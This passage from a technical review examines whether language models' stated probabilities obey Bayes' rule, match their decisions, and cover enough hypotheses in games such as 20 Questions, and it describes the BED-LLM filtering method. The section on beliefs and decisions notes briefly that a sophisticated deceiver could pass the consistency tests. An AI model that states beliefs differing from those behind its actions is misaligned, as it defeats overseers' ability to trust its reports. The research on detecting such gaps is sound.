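| Eagle, no | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Bayes' rule applied to the animal-first column gives the penguin a probability of 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, after a "yes", but the model's in-context belief is 0.60. The failure of self-consistency is therefore the same fact as the mismatch between the joint distributions.

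Nothing in the network forces a model's updates to agree with its stated prior and likelihoods. A language model multiplies probabilities along a text in the order it is written, so "penguin" followed by "yes" and "yes" followed by "penguin" are separate texts with separate probabilities. Even a perfect predictor of human writing could treat them differently, because the two orders may appear in different kinds of documents. Training on one order also doesn't reliably teach the other. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse.

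The columns also disagree about the penguin before anyone has answered. Its total is 0.30 with the animal first and 0.35 with the answer first. In a single distribution the two totals would agree, by the same averaging rule that gives the martingale property:

p(θ | x) = Σ p(θ | x, z) p(z | x)

Here x is what is already known and z is a further fact. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout for the probability of a condition, its probability given a further fact about the patient, and the probability of that fact. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was the most consistent on every task.

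### Dutch books across separate chats

Bayes' rule is about beliefs before and after evidence, but the prior and posterior must each be a valid distribution too. Dutch books test this. Treat each stated probability q_j as the price of a contract that pays $1 if event j happens, and let s_j be the number of contracts the model buys, with negative numbers for sales. The model's total payoff is

Σ s_j (1_j − q_j)

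where 1_j is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book is a choice of s_j that makes this sum negative whatever happens.

Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from forecasting benchmark questions to search for Dutch books, with ten scenarios for each of three rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers below in separate chats.

| Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: an event and its negation sum to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 50% and 55% |
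| Monotonicity: a narrower event is never more probable | Will Nvidia's shares close below $150 on any day in 2026? Below $140? | 80% and 90% |
| Extensionality: two wordings of one event get the same probability | Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will its death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% |

To exploit the Nvidia answers, a trader sells the model the $140 contract for 90 cents and buys the $150 contract from it for 80 cents, leaving the model 10 cents down. If the shares fall below $140 or never fall below $150, the contracts cancel out and the loss stays at 10 cents. If their lowest close is between $140 and $150, the model also owes the trader $1.

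The high violation rate in separate chats may overstate the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone could produce some violations. Each monotonicity scenario used six thresholds and counted as a violation if any of the 15 pairs was in the wrong order. One supposed rewording also changed the meaning, from courts blocking restrictions on postal ballots to courts striking them down. Qwen-2.5-32B gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which is coherent because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Wider gaps are harder to explain this way, such as Gemini's 35% for a Taiwan blockade and 88% for its negation, which should sum to 100%.

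Filbry and colleagues infer from the much lower rate within a single chat that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent shared representation to keep separate chats consistent. But the single-chat result is a weak test of belief, because a model with its earlier answer in context can subtract it from 100%. If Gemini did this on the Taiwan questions, it would give a blockade 35% when asked about the blockade first and 12% when asked about the negation first. Its answers would be coherent within each chat but would imply different beliefs across the two.

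The results of self-consistency tests depend on whether the experimenter asks for the prior, likelihood and posterior in separate chats or in one. Numbers from separate chats may disagree because the model's answers vary between prompts, even if it handles the evidence well. If all three are in one chat, the model can calculate the posterior from its earlier numbers, so a pass shows that it can do the arithmetic.

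### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

A model's stated probabilities could obey every rule above and still be unrelated to its decisions, so Yamin and colleagues compared the two. Their tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and children brought in with fever or crying, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The models gave the probability of the condition in one chat and, in another, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred.

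Inferring a belief from a decision normally requires knowing what the decision-maker wants. A doctor who hates missing a disease may diagnose it at a probability of 20%, while another waits for 60%. Yamin and colleagues don't assume particular preferences. They let the value of an action depend in any way on the action and the patient's true condition, and they allow some randomness in the choice. These assumptions still imply two testable conditions.

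One condition is sufficiency, which means that once the stated probability is known, the decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients but diagnoses 40 of them. If 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill and 20% of the others are, the decisions contain information that the stated 30% left out. The other condition is monotonicity, which means that as the stated probability rises, the choices should shift towards the actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

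All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much information the stated probability lacked, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true condition from that probability alone, then added the decision as a second predictor and measured how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
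| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The stated probabilities therefore captured most of what influenced the stronger models' decisions. The average reduction differed greatly by task, at 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. The results were more consistent with monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly satisfied it, six were compatible with a weaker version, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

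A model can fail sufficiency without concealing anything. It might estimate a probability of 28% for one patient and 34% for another, state 30% for both, and diagnose only the second. Its decisions would then carry information missing from its stated probabilities because it rounded them. Random variation between chats has the same effect, and is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's view that each answer is a noisy reading of one hidden belief.

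Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues show that when a model's preferences are unknown, no further test of its decisions and stated probabilities can add anything to these two. On the cases tested, a model that passes behaves like a near-rational decision-maker who holds the stated beliefs, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the averaging rule, so agreement between beliefs and decisions does not guarantee coherent probabilities.

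## Why do sampled hypotheses collapse onto a few candidates?

In games such as 20 Questions, where nobody can list every candidate, researchers can sample a model's in-context belief by repeatedly asking it for a single guess. The samples often show hypothesis collapse, meaning that the model mostly names the same few candidates even though many more fit the evidence.

### Collapse and other causes of repetition

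A Bayesian will name the same animal every time if it is the only one that fits all the answers so far, so repetition alone doesn't show collapse. Diagnosing collapse requires checking whether candidates missing from the samples also fit those answers.

A low temperature also makes samples repeat. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so 200 calls return the same name even if the model gives it a probability of only 5%. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own distribution, so if they still repeat often, that distribution is concentrated on a few names.

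Sampled hypotheses may be concentrated on a few candidates before the model sees any evidence. Suppose a model names Vincent van Gogh in 60% of calls before the game starts, and still does so after two answers that fit him no better than the other candidates. The model has a narrow prior but has updated correctly. If his share instead rises from 5% to 60% after those answers, the model has updated incorrectly. Sampling with an empty history distinguishes these cases. Choudhury and colleagues report both a prior heavily concentrated on a few hypotheses, even with careful prompting and a high temperature, and premature overconfidence that became more pronounced as the history grew.

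Collapse is a separate problem from sampling hypotheses that contradict the history. A model may sample Van Gogh a hundred times, and every sample may fit the evidence. A more varied list may include people whom the answers have ruled out.

### Two examples from 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 independent samples from a model after two answers in a game about famous people. The prompt told the model to brainstorm a diverse pool of people and to avoid defaulting to the most famous, but the samples were still heavily concentrated on a handful of prominent figures, such as Van Gogh.

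In another game, GPT-4o-mini was told that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice. Its 15 hypotheses were varied, with 13 men ranging from Frederick Douglass to Nelson Mandela, but they also included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, despite the answer that the person was male. These single examples show that the faults occur, but not how often.

Choudhury and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that informative questions ask about very different things, which may make the answers hard for a model to combine. The other is that a user's secret choice or personal taste is hard to predict from anything but the user's answers. In-context learning may work mainly by helping a model recognise a kind of task from its training, and the answers do little to help with that. These conjectures could explain why models neglect the history, but not why a prior is already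 narrow before any answers arrive.

### What 200 samples miss

A hypothesis with probability p is missing from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model gives a valid hypothesis a probability of 0.5%, 200 samples will miss it with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 600 samples.

The effective number of hypotheses measures how concentrated a distribution is:

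effective number = 1 / Σ p(θ)²

If one candidate has probability 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the inverse of the sum of squared probabilities is 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. The distribution over these five candidates is about as concentrated as an even split between two or three.

Now suppose that the history leaves 100 people equally likely. The table compares a model that samples them evenly with one that has collapsed.

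| Model's distribution | Effective number | Different people expected in 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for each person | 100 | 87 |
| 60% for one person, 9% for each of four others, and 4% spread evenly over the other 95 | 2.5 | 13 |

With ten times as many samples, the collapsed model would still produce only about 59 of the 100 people.

A missing hypothesis harms every later step that uses the samples as its list of candidates. Reweighting cannot bring it back. As new answers eliminate wrong candidates, reweighting rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, so a wrong person can end up with a weight of one. Only new samples can add the missing name, and they come from the same model. If its probability is still 0.5%, another 200 samples will again miss it 37% of the time.

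Collapse also distorts the choice of questions. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy over the hypotheses. When each candidate implies a definite answer, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer. Suppose 30 of the 100 people are artists, but the samples contain only artists, with Van Gogh at 60% and four others at 10% each.

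| Question | Expected gain computed from the samples | Expected gain over all 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Is it Van Gogh? | 0.97 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Is the person an artist? | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

The rule picks the nearly useless question over the good one. Filbry and colleagues warn against judging a method by one game. A model that collapses onto a single hypothesis may happen to be right and beat an exact Bayesian, but over many games it will sometimes rule out the true hypothesis and do worse on average.

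### Why a higher temperature is a limited remedy

In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's leading token was sometimes too probable for a higher temperature to make the samples more varied. A temperature of 2 would only reduce odds of 1.2 million to one in that token's favor to about 1,100 to one.

The model's most common answer can also be arbitrary. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, which puts the effective number of answers below 1.7. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

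Flattening the distribution also makes invalid tokens more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 14 language models. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of them wrong in any given place. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but a higher temperature raises all of these probabilities at once. Suppose that the favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, ten valid alternatives share 0.05, and 50,000 invalid tokens share the other 0.05. At a temperature of 1.5, the favourite falls to 0.15 and the invalid tokens rise to a total of 0.80, while the valid alternatives still share only about 0.05.

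Software can cut off the least probable tokens, but this works only if the valid ones rank highest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that valid and invalid tokens were often interleaved in the ranking during story writing. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named a random US state, the valid tokens did rank highest. Keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones then gave full validity and diversity at a suitable temperature, but in practice nobody knows how many valid tokens there are for an open question.

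The loss of diversity compounds when an answer takes several tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a bound on diversity for a model whose token probabilities fall geometrically with rank. If nearly all outputs must be valid and each requires m choices among several valid tokens, diversity is at most about 1/2ᵐ of its maximum, or about an eighth for three choices.

Raising the temperature can still help when many different outputs are acceptable, as with story plans. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote 16 plans for each of 6,295 story passages. With independent sampling, at least one plan made the real text easier to predict (a 5% improvement in perplexity) for 1,921 passages at the ordinary temperature and for 5,326 at a temperature of 1.5. Hypotheses in 20 Questions are more constrained, because each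 must be a real person or animal that fits the answers.

### How post-training narrows the samples

Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models sampled worse than their base models in all three families they compared. To isolate the cause, they took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version and added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sampling error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. More training alone did not raise the error. A version of the same base model trained further on code, without instruction data, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203. The base models also sampled unreliably, so instruction tuning worsens an existing weakness.

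*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of output diversity through each stage of training in Olmo 3, an openly documented family of 7-billion-parameter models. On 15 tasks, including summarising, coding and story writing, the researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The "Think" models are trained to reason in writing before answering, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

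| Version | Fine-tuning on sample answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning therefore causes little of the loss of diversity here. The training data seems to matter more than the training method. The Think models learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, and fine-tuning removed most of their diversity. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, and a second round of fine-tuning on more varied data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

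Averaged over the tasks, the effective number of distinct outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of 16. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3. Karouzos and colleagues then stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell on hard tasks but diversity did not recover, so the written reasoning had not caused the loss of diversity.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following exact instructions, but only 38% remained on short programming problems. Eliminating wrong answers is comparable to a Bayesian becoming justifiably certain, and only the narrowing among correct answers resembles hypothesis collapse. None of these tasks asked a model to update on evidence, so the results support the idea that post-training causes collapse, but they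 don't show how much of the collapse in 20 Questions it causes.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a further cause, which they call typicality bias: people who rate answers prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. If α is the strength of this preference and r is now the true quality of an answer, the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty β becomes

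q_new(y) ∝ q(y)^γ exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, training then acts like a lower temperature. Suppose the original model gives one candidate a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each, so the effective number of candidates is 6.25. With γ = 2, the top candidate's probability rises to 0.56 and the effective number falls to 2.9.

Typicality bias is unlikely to be the main cause. Jang and colleagues saw the same loss in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised, without reinforcement learning from human ratings. In a poem-writing test by Zhang and colleagues, most of the loss came before training on preferred answers, the stage at which typicality bias would enter. A 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity, then 20.8% after fine-tuning on sample answers and 10.8% after training on preferred answers.

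### Early commitments and drifting targets

A model can also settle on one hypothesis during a conversation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, call this "early posterior collapse". For example, a user asks for help with a memo for a "review", and the model assumes it means a board meeting. When the user explains that the review is about a failed software release, the model adds the new facts but keeps the tone of a board presentation.

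Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 55.4% and 45.7%, respectively. These order effects may have other causes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results. They differ from collapse in independent samples, where each prompt contains the questions and answers but no earlier guess.

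Concentrated answers do not show that a model is holding on to one hypothesis. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in 20 Questions, so that the model secretly chose one of ten numbered candidates and answered questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which candidate the model had chosen, so the question could not affect the main game. They set the temperature to zero where the software allowed it. The table shows the drift rate, which is the number of times the model changed its candidate divided by the number of turns.

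| Model | Choosing a number | Choosing a thing or creature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In most setups, the target changed at least once in every game. GPT-4o's spoken answers never contradicted each other, so answers can be consistent even when the target changes. The target probably changes because the conversation contains no record of the choice, so the model has to reconstruct it at every turn.

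The drift rate counts all of these changes, including some that Bayes' rule would allow. With clear yes-or-no answers, the leading candidate keeps its lead until an answer rules it out. If the model never fixed a target, switching candidates after such an answer may be a sensible update, but switching without one is not.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to keep its distribution over the numbers close to its starting distribution. Drift fell from 37% to 14%, but the model's stated answers still contradicted each other in every game.

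### What lists and stated probabilities recover

Asking for many hypotheses in one reply, known as batch prompting, avoids much of the repetition. Choudhury and colleagues use this method and write the probability of a list of N hypotheses as

p_LLM(θ₁, …, θ_N; h) = Π p_LLM(θₙ; [θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁, h])

Each new hypothesis depends on the earlier ones. The prompt forbids repeats and asks the model to vary features that the clues leave open. In Jang and colleagues' tests on five target distributions, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52 when it gave one sample per call and 0.03 when it wrote a list. Asking it to reason step by step before each single sample lowered the error only to 0.43.

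However, a list without repeats loses information about probability. Fifteen different names count once each, whether the model assigns them equal probabilities or assigns one a much higher probability than the rest. Choudhury and colleagues accept this loss and weight the hypotheses equally because they don't trust the model's own probabilities.

Verbalised sampling is another attempt to recover the weights. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers and a probability for each. In their poem test, the preference-trained model kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with this method, compared with 24% with direct requests. On 40 questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a US state", the method covered more of the answers than direct requests did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

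Much of this gain comes from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and verbalised sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalised sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalised sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

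These results qualify Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at inference time alone cannot solve diversity collapse. They tested whether diversity recovered when models answered without reasoning, but asking for a list is a different task and can draw on knowledge that does not appear in single samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that when models stated a distribution of human behaviour directly, it tended to be more accurate than one built from repeated samples.

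A more varied set of hypotheses is still not a posterior. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states with how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text, and found a KL divergence of only 0.12. Frequency in web text is a reasonable guide to what a base model would write, but someone choosing a secret state may follow a quite different distribution. A longer list can also contain hypotheses that don't fit the evidence, as GPT-4o-mini's list of 15 civil rights figures did.

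## What does filtering sampled hypotheses against the evidence repair?

In one game, GPT-4o-mini wrongly included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list of men associated with civil rights. Checking whether one named person is male is much easier than writing a list in which every name satisfies two clues. Filtering uses this difference by having the model check each sampled hypothesis against the past answers one at a time, after which software discards those that fail. The filter in Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM removed both women and kept all the men.

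### The BED-LLM update

Before each new question in 20 Questions, BED-LLM rebuilds its list of hypotheses:

1. It keeps every hypothesis from the previous turn that fits the newest answer. These hypotheses have already passed the checks on earlier answers.
2. It uses batch prompting to sample new hypotheses, with the history in the prompt and the temperature at 1.3.
3. For each new hypothesis θ and each past question xᵢ, it reads the probability p_LLM(yᵢ; [θ, xᵢ]) that the model assigns to the answer yᵢ that the player received. It rejects θ if any of these probabilities is below 0.2.
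4. It removes duplicates. If fewer than 15 hypotheses remain, it samples and filters again, up to three times.
5. It gives every remaining hypothesis the same weight.

For each prediction, the model gets one hypothesis and one question, without the rest of the conversation. When Choudhury and colleagues included the conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and target set, and the average dropped from 68.6% to 64.1%.

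Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, describes the resulting belief as a combination of in-context learning and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling gives exact Bayesian posteriors under certain conditions, but BED-LLM meets only some of them.

### When rejection sampling is exact

Suppose that each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question. Draw hypotheses from the prior and discard those that contradict the history. The probability that a surviving draw is θ is then

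p(θ) × fit(θ, h) / Σ p(θ′) × fit(θ′, h)

where fit(θ, h) is 1 if θ agrees with every answer and 0 otherwise. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 0 or 1, so the survivors are samples from the exact posterior. A hypothesis that was twice as probable as another in the prior still appears twice as often among the survivors.

The method also works for noisy evidence if it keeps each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood. In the two-coin example, three heads have a probability of 0.125 under the fair coin and 0.512 under the biased one. If the two coins are drawn equally often, the fair coin makes up 0.125/(0.125 + 0.512), or 0.196, of the draws that are kept, which is its correct posterior.

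Exact rejection sampling soon requires many draws, because the share it keeps equals the prior probability of the history. If each answer halves the remaining probability, only one draw in 1,024 is left after ten answers, so keeping 15 samples would take about 15,000 draws.

BED-LLM avoids most of this work by sampling with the history already in the prompt, so more of the samples fit. But the samples that pass the filter then appear in proportion to the model's in-context belief p_LLM(θ; h) instead of the prior. The result would still be exact if that belief were already correct and the answers were definite, because the filter would have nothing to remove. If the belief has collapsed onto a few candidates, however, the samples that pass will be just as concentrated.

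Removing duplicate hypotheses and weighting the rest equally discards how often the model sampled each one. The final belief is exactly Bayesian if all hypotheses were equally probable at the start, each one determines its answers with certainty, and the list contains every hypothesis that fits the evidence. If the list is incomplete but the other conditions hold, the final belief is the correct posterior restricted to the hypotheses found so far.

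Hypotheses can be added to the list late without changing this result, because BED-LLM checks each new hypothesis against the whole history. If all hypotheses start with equal probability and the answers are definite, one added late gets the same weight as if it had been on the list from the first turn.

Choudhury and colleagues place their update between in-context and Bayesian updating. They expect it to be closer to Bayesian updating in their experiments, partly because the filter often removes a large share of the samples, especially late in a game. Hypotheses also stay on the list until an answer contradicts them, as they would under Bayes' rule.

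### A case with four hypotheses

An invented example shows the effect of each step. After some history, the true posterior gives hypotheses A, B and C equal probability and D zero. The model samples A 70% of the time, B 10%, C never and D 20%. The last column gives the total variation distance from the true posterior, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

| Belief | A | B | C | D | Distance |
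|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw samples | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.567 |
| After filtering | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.542 |
| After equal weighting | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

Filtering removes D but barely reduces the distance. Rescaling then splits D's 0.2 between A and B in their existing ratio of seven to one, so most of it goes to A, which was already too probable.

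With definite answers and a perfect checker, filtering can never increase this distance. It takes probability only from impossible hypotheses, and it never lowers the probability of a possible one. Its effect on the KL divergence is also easy to calculate. If p is the true posterior, q is the raw belief and r is the share of q that the filter rejects, then

KL(p ‖ q after filtering) = KL(p ‖ q) + log(1 − r)

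Rejecting 20% of the samples therefore lowers a finite divergence by 0.223 nats, whatever the other errors are. In this example, the divergence is infinite before and after filtering, because C is possible but has zero probability in the sampled distribution.

Equal weighting helps more here because the true posterior happens to be even. If the true probabilities were 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and zero for the others, the distance would be 0.2 for the raw samples and 0.025 after filtering, but 0.4 after equal weighting.

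None of these steps can add C. Independent calls with the same prompt would never produce it, because the model's chance of sampling it is zero. Sampling a new batch with a prompt that rules out A and B might produce it. If C then passed the checks, equal weighting would give each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, and the distance would be zero.

If the next answer contradicts both A and B, we can at least tell from the empty list that a hypothesis is missing. If it contradicts only B, filtering leaves A with a probability of one, even though C may still be possible.

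Filtering can do little about the collapse onto Van Gogh described earlier. The answers before those 200 samples had established that the person was known for contributions to the arts but not to science. According to Rainforth's full counts, the model named only six people across the samples.

| Person | Samples out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh | 93 |
| Salvador Dalí | 44 |
| Frida Kahlo | 37 |
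| Georgia O'Keeffe | 10 |
| August Wilson | 8 |
| Auguste Rodin | 8 |

All six artists fit both answers, so a correct filter would leave the counts unchanged. Weighting the six equally would lower Van Gogh's share from 46.5% to 16.7%, but every other artist would still have a probability of zero. BED-LLM therefore relies on batch prompting as well as filtering, and the two steps address separate faults.

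### How beliefs affect the choice of question

BED-LLM uses its hypotheses to choose the next question, so the success of a game depends on both the beliefs and the rule for choosing questions. The model proposes 15 questions, and the software selects the one with the highest expected information gain. For hypotheses that don't fix every answer, the gain from a question x with answer y is

EIG(x) = H[p(y; x)] − average over θ of H[p(y; [θ, x])]

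The first term is the uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the player knew the hidden target. A good question has an unpredictable answer that would become predictable if the player knew the target.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who he was, so the gain is 0.80. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who someone is rarely reveals this preference, so 0.88 bits would remain and the gain is only 0.01.

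Hypotheses that contradict the evidence distort this calculation. Suppose a player knows that the target is male, but the unfiltered list contains 13 men and two women. Asking again whether the target is male then has an apparent gain of 0.57 bits. After filtering removes the two women, the gain is zero.

About ten hypotheses may be enough to rank the candidate questions. In one game with GPT-4o-mini, Choudhury and colleagues compared five questions using lists of up to 85 hypotheses, and ten hypotheses gave the same ranking as 85. So more samples from the same source would not have changed the choice in that game. But if the source never produces certain hypotheses, the ranking can stabilise with the wrong question at the top.

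### Results in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on three sets of 100 hidden targets: animals, celebrities and a mixed set that included plants, professions and mythical creatures. The questioner knew the category but never saw the list of targets. Direct guesses counted towards the limit of 20 questions.

The table compares the success rate with raw in-context beliefs and with BED-LLM's filtered beliefs. Both versions chose questions by expected information gain.

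| Model | Animals, raw → filtered | Celebrities, raw → filtered | Things, raw → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% → 88% | 16% → 72% | 19% → 49% |
| GPT-4o | 25% → 93% | 52% → 86% | 19% → 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% → 63% | 24% → 58% | 11% → 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33% → 79% | 27% → 55% | 15% → 55% |
| Mistral-Large | 53% → 95% | 31% → 91% | 19% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% → 95% | 26% → 84% | 24% → 62% |

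Filtering the beliefs raised the success rate in all 18 comparisons, from an average of 27% to 71%. The standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern. The smallest gain was 15 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on "things".

Filtering alone may not have caused these gains. The paper's text describes the raw version as BED-LLM without the filter, but its summary of the methods replaces the whole filtered belief with p_LLM(θ; h). That could also remove the prompt for varied batches, the removal of duplicates and the equal weights. The appendix describes several of the other methods in more detail, but not this one. The rise from 25% to 93% for GPT-4o on animals may therefore reflect the whole belief update, and the filter's own share could be smaller.

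Other versions of the method separate the effect of the beliefs from that of the questions. The averages below are over the six models.

| Beliefs | Rule for choosing the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Expected information gain (BED-LLM) | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| Filtered | Uncertainty about the answer only | 76.2% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| Filtered | Most even split of the hypotheses | 74.5% | 52.2% | 39.7% |
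| Filtered | Information gain computed from in-context updates | 60.5% | 38.7% | 27.5% |
| Filtered | The model picks from the candidate questions | 50.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Raw | Expected information gain | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| None stated | The model simply writes the next question | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |

Filtering the model's beliefs helped more than using a better rule to choose questions. Picking the question that split a filtered list most evenly beat the full information-gain calculation on raw beliefs in all 18 comparisons, even though the simpler rule treats every answer as certain. With raw beliefs, the information-gain calculation did worse than letting the model write a question in 11 of the 18. GPT-4o, for example, found 45% of the animals without any explicit beliefs and 25% when it chose questions using its raw beliefs.

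But filtering alone was not enough. When the model received the filtered hypotheses and candidate questions but chose which question to ask on its own, its success rate averaged 39%, compared with 71% for BED-LLM.

### Planning with in-context updates

One of these versions tests whether in-context updates are reliable enough for planning. It uses the data–estimation pairing, in which the model predicts the answer before the hypothesis. For each candidate question, the software reads the model's probability of each possible answer. It then adds each answer to the prompt in turn, samples hypotheses and estimates their entropy. The expected information gain is the entropy of the pooled hypotheses minus the average entropy after each answer.

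This version did worse than BED-LLM in every comparison. GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 70%, and the average over all models and target sets fell from 71% to 42%. The version that considered only the uncertainty of the answer did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other.

Collapse helps explain the result. If the model names Van Gogh whether the imagined answer is "yes" or "no", the question appears to provide no information. Computing the gain from the answers avoids this problem because there are only two, and the model can predict them separately for each hypothesis.

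Choudhury and colleagues give another reason, which is that a player should choose questions by anticipating the update that will actually follow. Data–estimation anticipates an in-context update, but their method updates by filtering, and they expect a Bayesian calculation to approximate the filter's effect better. The belief implied by data–estimation can also change with the question the player is considering, even before anyone answers. This is the same failure of the averaging rule that gave the penguin a probability of 0.30 in one order and 0.35 in the other.

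### Computing time and extra model calls

BED-LLM needs many more model calls than direct prompting. After ten answers, each new hypothesis needs up to ten checks, while a hypothesis kept from the previous turn needs only one. Scoring 15 questions against 15 hypotheses takes another 225 predictions, although each needs only the probabilities of a one-word answer.

Choudhury and colleagues timed the methods with Qwen2.5-72B on all 100 animals.

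| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| The model simply writes each question | 26 minutes |
| BED-LLM | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| Raw beliefs with expected information gain | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| Data–estimation | 41 hours 14 minutes |

In this test, BED-LLM took 5.6 times as long as direct prompting. It was still faster than the version with raw beliefs, because better hypotheses ended the games sooner, which saved more time than the filter's checks took.

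In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead move much of the work into training by rewarding a model for asking questions with high expected information gain.

### When the checker is wrong

Each check can be wrong, so the chance that a filter makes a mistake grows with the length of the game. If each check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting the true hypothesis, that hypothesis has only a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of surviving 20 answers. Sampling it again won't help if the model then gives the same wrong probability. Wrongly keeping an impossible hypothesis is usually less serious, because a later answer may still remove it.

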